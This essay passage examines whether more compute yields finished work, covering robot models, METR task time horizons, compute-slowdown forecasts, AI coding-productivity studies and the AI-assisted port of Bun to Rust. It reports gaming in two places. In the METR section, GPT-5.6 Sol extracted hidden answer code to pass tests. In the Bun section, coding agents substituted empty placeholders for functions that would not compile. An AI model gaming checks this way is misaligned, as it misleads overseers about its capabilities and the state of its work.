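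Physical Intelligence's reply is to build robots on language models and show what they gain. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, *π0.7* combines Google's Gemma3 language model, with four billion parameters, and a smaller network that generates the movements. The company's experiments with the previous generation help to show where the knowledge comes from. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the success rate at moving requested objects after the company removed one source of training data at a time:

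| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No captioned images or questions from the web | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped the robot recognise objects it had never handled, but otherwise made almost no difference. The experiment understates the web's contribution, because every version started from a model already trained on pictures and text. Even so, recordings of robots mattered more. With no training on robot data, GPT-4 did worse at choosing the robot's next step than every alternative the team tried.

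These results support LeCun's view that text is not enough, but they also show that a language model can be a useful part of a robot. They cannot settle his larger claim, because tidying a kitchen requires far less than human-level intelligence. Robot builders disagree about how much to rely on models made for other purposes. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* treats such models as a crutch, and the company trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data. The data covers about 30 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, although a child also starts with whatever abilities are innate.

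### Unfamiliar homes and workplaces

*π0.5* put dishes in the sink, clothes in a basket and items in a drawer in three real homes that were new to it. Each task took two to five minutes. The team gave credit for each completed step, so the robot could score high without finishing a task. It repeatedly failed with unusual drawer handles and stiff cabinets, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

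Its successor followed sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) also describes a test in which it had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. On its own, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. The model also folded laundry with two heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data, about as successfully as experienced human operators did on their first attempt with those arms.

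Working for paying customers is a harder test than working in a mock kitchen. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.6 model ran a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's without help 92% of the time, and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At that rate, the laundry robot would need a person's help for almost 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

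All of these figures come from the developers. Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that Generalist's announcement included no independent validation. Outside tests should become easier, because on 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets other companies run its models on their own robots. These companies can also upload recordings and train the models further, which adds local data that a larger cluster cannot supply.

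## Software work: longer tasks and finished products

Software has two advantages over robotics. Developers can train models on enormous amounts of existing code, and a computer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests. If extra compute leads to finished work anywhere outside games and mathematics, it should do so in software. Researchers have measured both the tasks a model can complete and the products programmers release.

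### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, a method it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.

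An AI agent, which is a model with tools for editing files and running programs, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do by how long they take a person, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% is an average, and success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

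According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for later models, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
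| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days.

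The 80% column matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons were almost equal. Higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. Extrapolating the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of only about three and a half minutes, though METR says measuring it properly would take many more short tasks.

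### Readings above 16 hours

METR warns that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs many tasks the model can't do, but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few lucky runs on those tasks can move the estimate by many hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already was.

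Cheating can distort the result even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

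The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in those times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports a kink between 2 and 30 minutes in the relationship between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI. The increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks may therefore differ from the increase from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, even though the time rises tenfold in both cases.

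In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially while performance on work that needs judgement lagged behind.

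### What compute adds to the horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. As methods get better, A^β grows and further ideas become harder to find. Progress can stay steady only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too.

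Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if F is a power law with some exponent γ. The result is:

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with a simple continuation of the trend, the milestones arrive later:

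| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown. These estimates also assume that F stays a power law. When the team allowed for diminishing returns to training compute, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

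To check the power law, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are built with nearly the same methods, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of compute. The estimated exponent γ was 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

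We can use this exponent to roughly test the middle claim, that growth in compute is the main cause of progress. Training compute grows fourfold a year, which would make the horizon grow 1.9-fold a year if methods stayed the same. The horizon grew 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month doubling time and about sevenfold at the more recent one. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs account for about half of the earlier growth and a third of the later growth. The rest came from better methods, including the reasoning that lets newer models use more inference compute.

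### Whether better methods depend on compute

Whitfill and his co-authors would also attribute most of the remainder to compute, because their model assumes that the compute available for experiments limits the search for better methods. They call this assumption contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without additional hardware. The comparison of Llama and Qwen doesn't test the assumption, because methods barely changed within each family.

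The recent acceleration fits the model poorly. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 129 days, so its growth rate rose by about 65%. In the model, compute growth would have to speed up by the same proportion, from fourfold to almost tenfold a year. Growth in the size of the largest AI data centre has sped up much less, from doubling every nine months to every seven, although site size is only a rough guide to a company's research compute.

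A METR study of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 gives more direct evidence. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true rate could be between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the speed-up, and it attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

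If that is right, research labour, and not only compute, can limit progress. However, Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The speed-up also concerns tasks that are easy to score, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

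Whitfill and his co-authors also tried adding human researchers to their model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI can add research labour much faster than hiring can. If total effective labour grew fourfold a year, the same constants would give a slowdown of about a third. A compute shortage would then still delay long horizons, but by less than the paper forecasts.

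This AI labour also requires chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that the top tenth used at least $23,000. Whitfill and his co-authors counted compute for training and experiments but not for inference, so their model leaves out the hardware that runs these assistants. A large cluster may therefore speed up research by supplying more AI labour, an effect the model doesn't capture.

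### Real tasks inside a company

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so a new contractor could start on them straight away. Work in a company depends on earlier conversations, familiar code and goals that may change. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
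| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the agents' 50% horizon in October was probably below four hours, compared with 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's suite in the spring. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the forecasts overstate AI's abilities, but his case for slow growth is weaker, at least in these figures. In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%), so their real-world horizon more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend predicts about a threefold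 rise. OpenAI made these estimates itself, and its researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with records of their AI use. They used a matched event study, which compares how developers' activity changes after they adopt a tool with how it changes among similar developers who haven't adopted it.

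Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code, raised programmers' activity by 40%, measured in commits (saved sets of changes to a program). The cumulative gain rose to 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and to 180% with agents that work alone. But the 180% gain in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, which are versions published for others to use.

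Demirer and his co-authors explain this as a weak-link problem, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that neither can replace any of the other, and higher values mean they can replace each other more easily. If AI and human effort start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to this production function:

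output = (½ · M⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

M is the work done by AI and H is the work done by people, both measured relative to their starting levels. If M rises to 2.8, matching the 180% gain in commits, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the result is close to the observed 30%. It shows why an even better coding model might add little unless the human part of the work changes too.

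The study has weaknesses. Developers decide when to adopt a tool, and they may be more likely to adopt one when they are about to start a busy project. Matching can't fully correct for this. Commits also vary in size, and the newest agents may not have been in use long enough for their effect on releases to appear.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a much smaller effect in an earlier period of adoption. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The two studies cover different tools and developers, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI increases output.

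### A company that told its developers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of a program. That number rose to 2.09 times the baseline.

A public target gives people a reason to inflate the count, for instance by splitting one change into several. The team found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and each developer's output rose when they started using AI but changed little around the date of the announcement. Developers took about nine months of using the tools to double their output, so short trials may underestimate the eventual effect.

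Some of the gain may have come from longer hours. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. The study has no data from the company's issue tracker, where staff record faults and requests, so it can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. It covers a single company, and because it counts changes to code, it doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

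### Review, unclear goals and demand

Somebody still has to decide whether a code change is safe to accept. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active people probably caused it. Among contributors whose work was most heavily automated, the share of pull requests reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less often than other people's before they had agents.

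Companies can also use AI to review code, which eases some of this bottleneck but increases demand for inference compute. AI review works best when the reviewer can tell what counts as a fault. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly and automatically score the quality of a research question or product plan.

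Demand sets a separate limit. Demirer and his co-authors found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may mostly take users from others. A larger training cluster can make an app cheaper to write without increasing demand for it.

Even inside an AI company, speed-ups for individuals lead to smaller gains in the company's overall progress. Some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

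### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors kept causing crashes. The language Rust catches many such errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

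He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the code, and then tried the process on three files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another corrected it. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a task list. They then worked through Bun's existing tests until every one passed on all six platforms.

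The project succeeded partly because it avoided most of the usual bottlenecks. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had millions of users and a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Sumner still watched the agents for most of the 11 days and had to change their instructions several times. At one point they were deleting one another's work, and at another they were substituting empty placeholders for functions that wouldn't compile.

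At list prices, the AI work cost about $165,000, far less than the price of a large cluster. The port depended on a leading model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, but Sumner does not compare it with a smaller one, which would show how much its training compute mattered. Slow disks on a rented machine caused one of the main delays, which more AI chips would not have fixed.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. Some of his account can be checked. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found that version's number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner also lists 19 bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version fixes.

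Even here, finishing the code did not lead to an immediate release. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, then put it through 11 rounds of security review and continuous automated testing. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, the latest standard release of Bun was still the Zig version, and the public could get the Rust version only as a test build.
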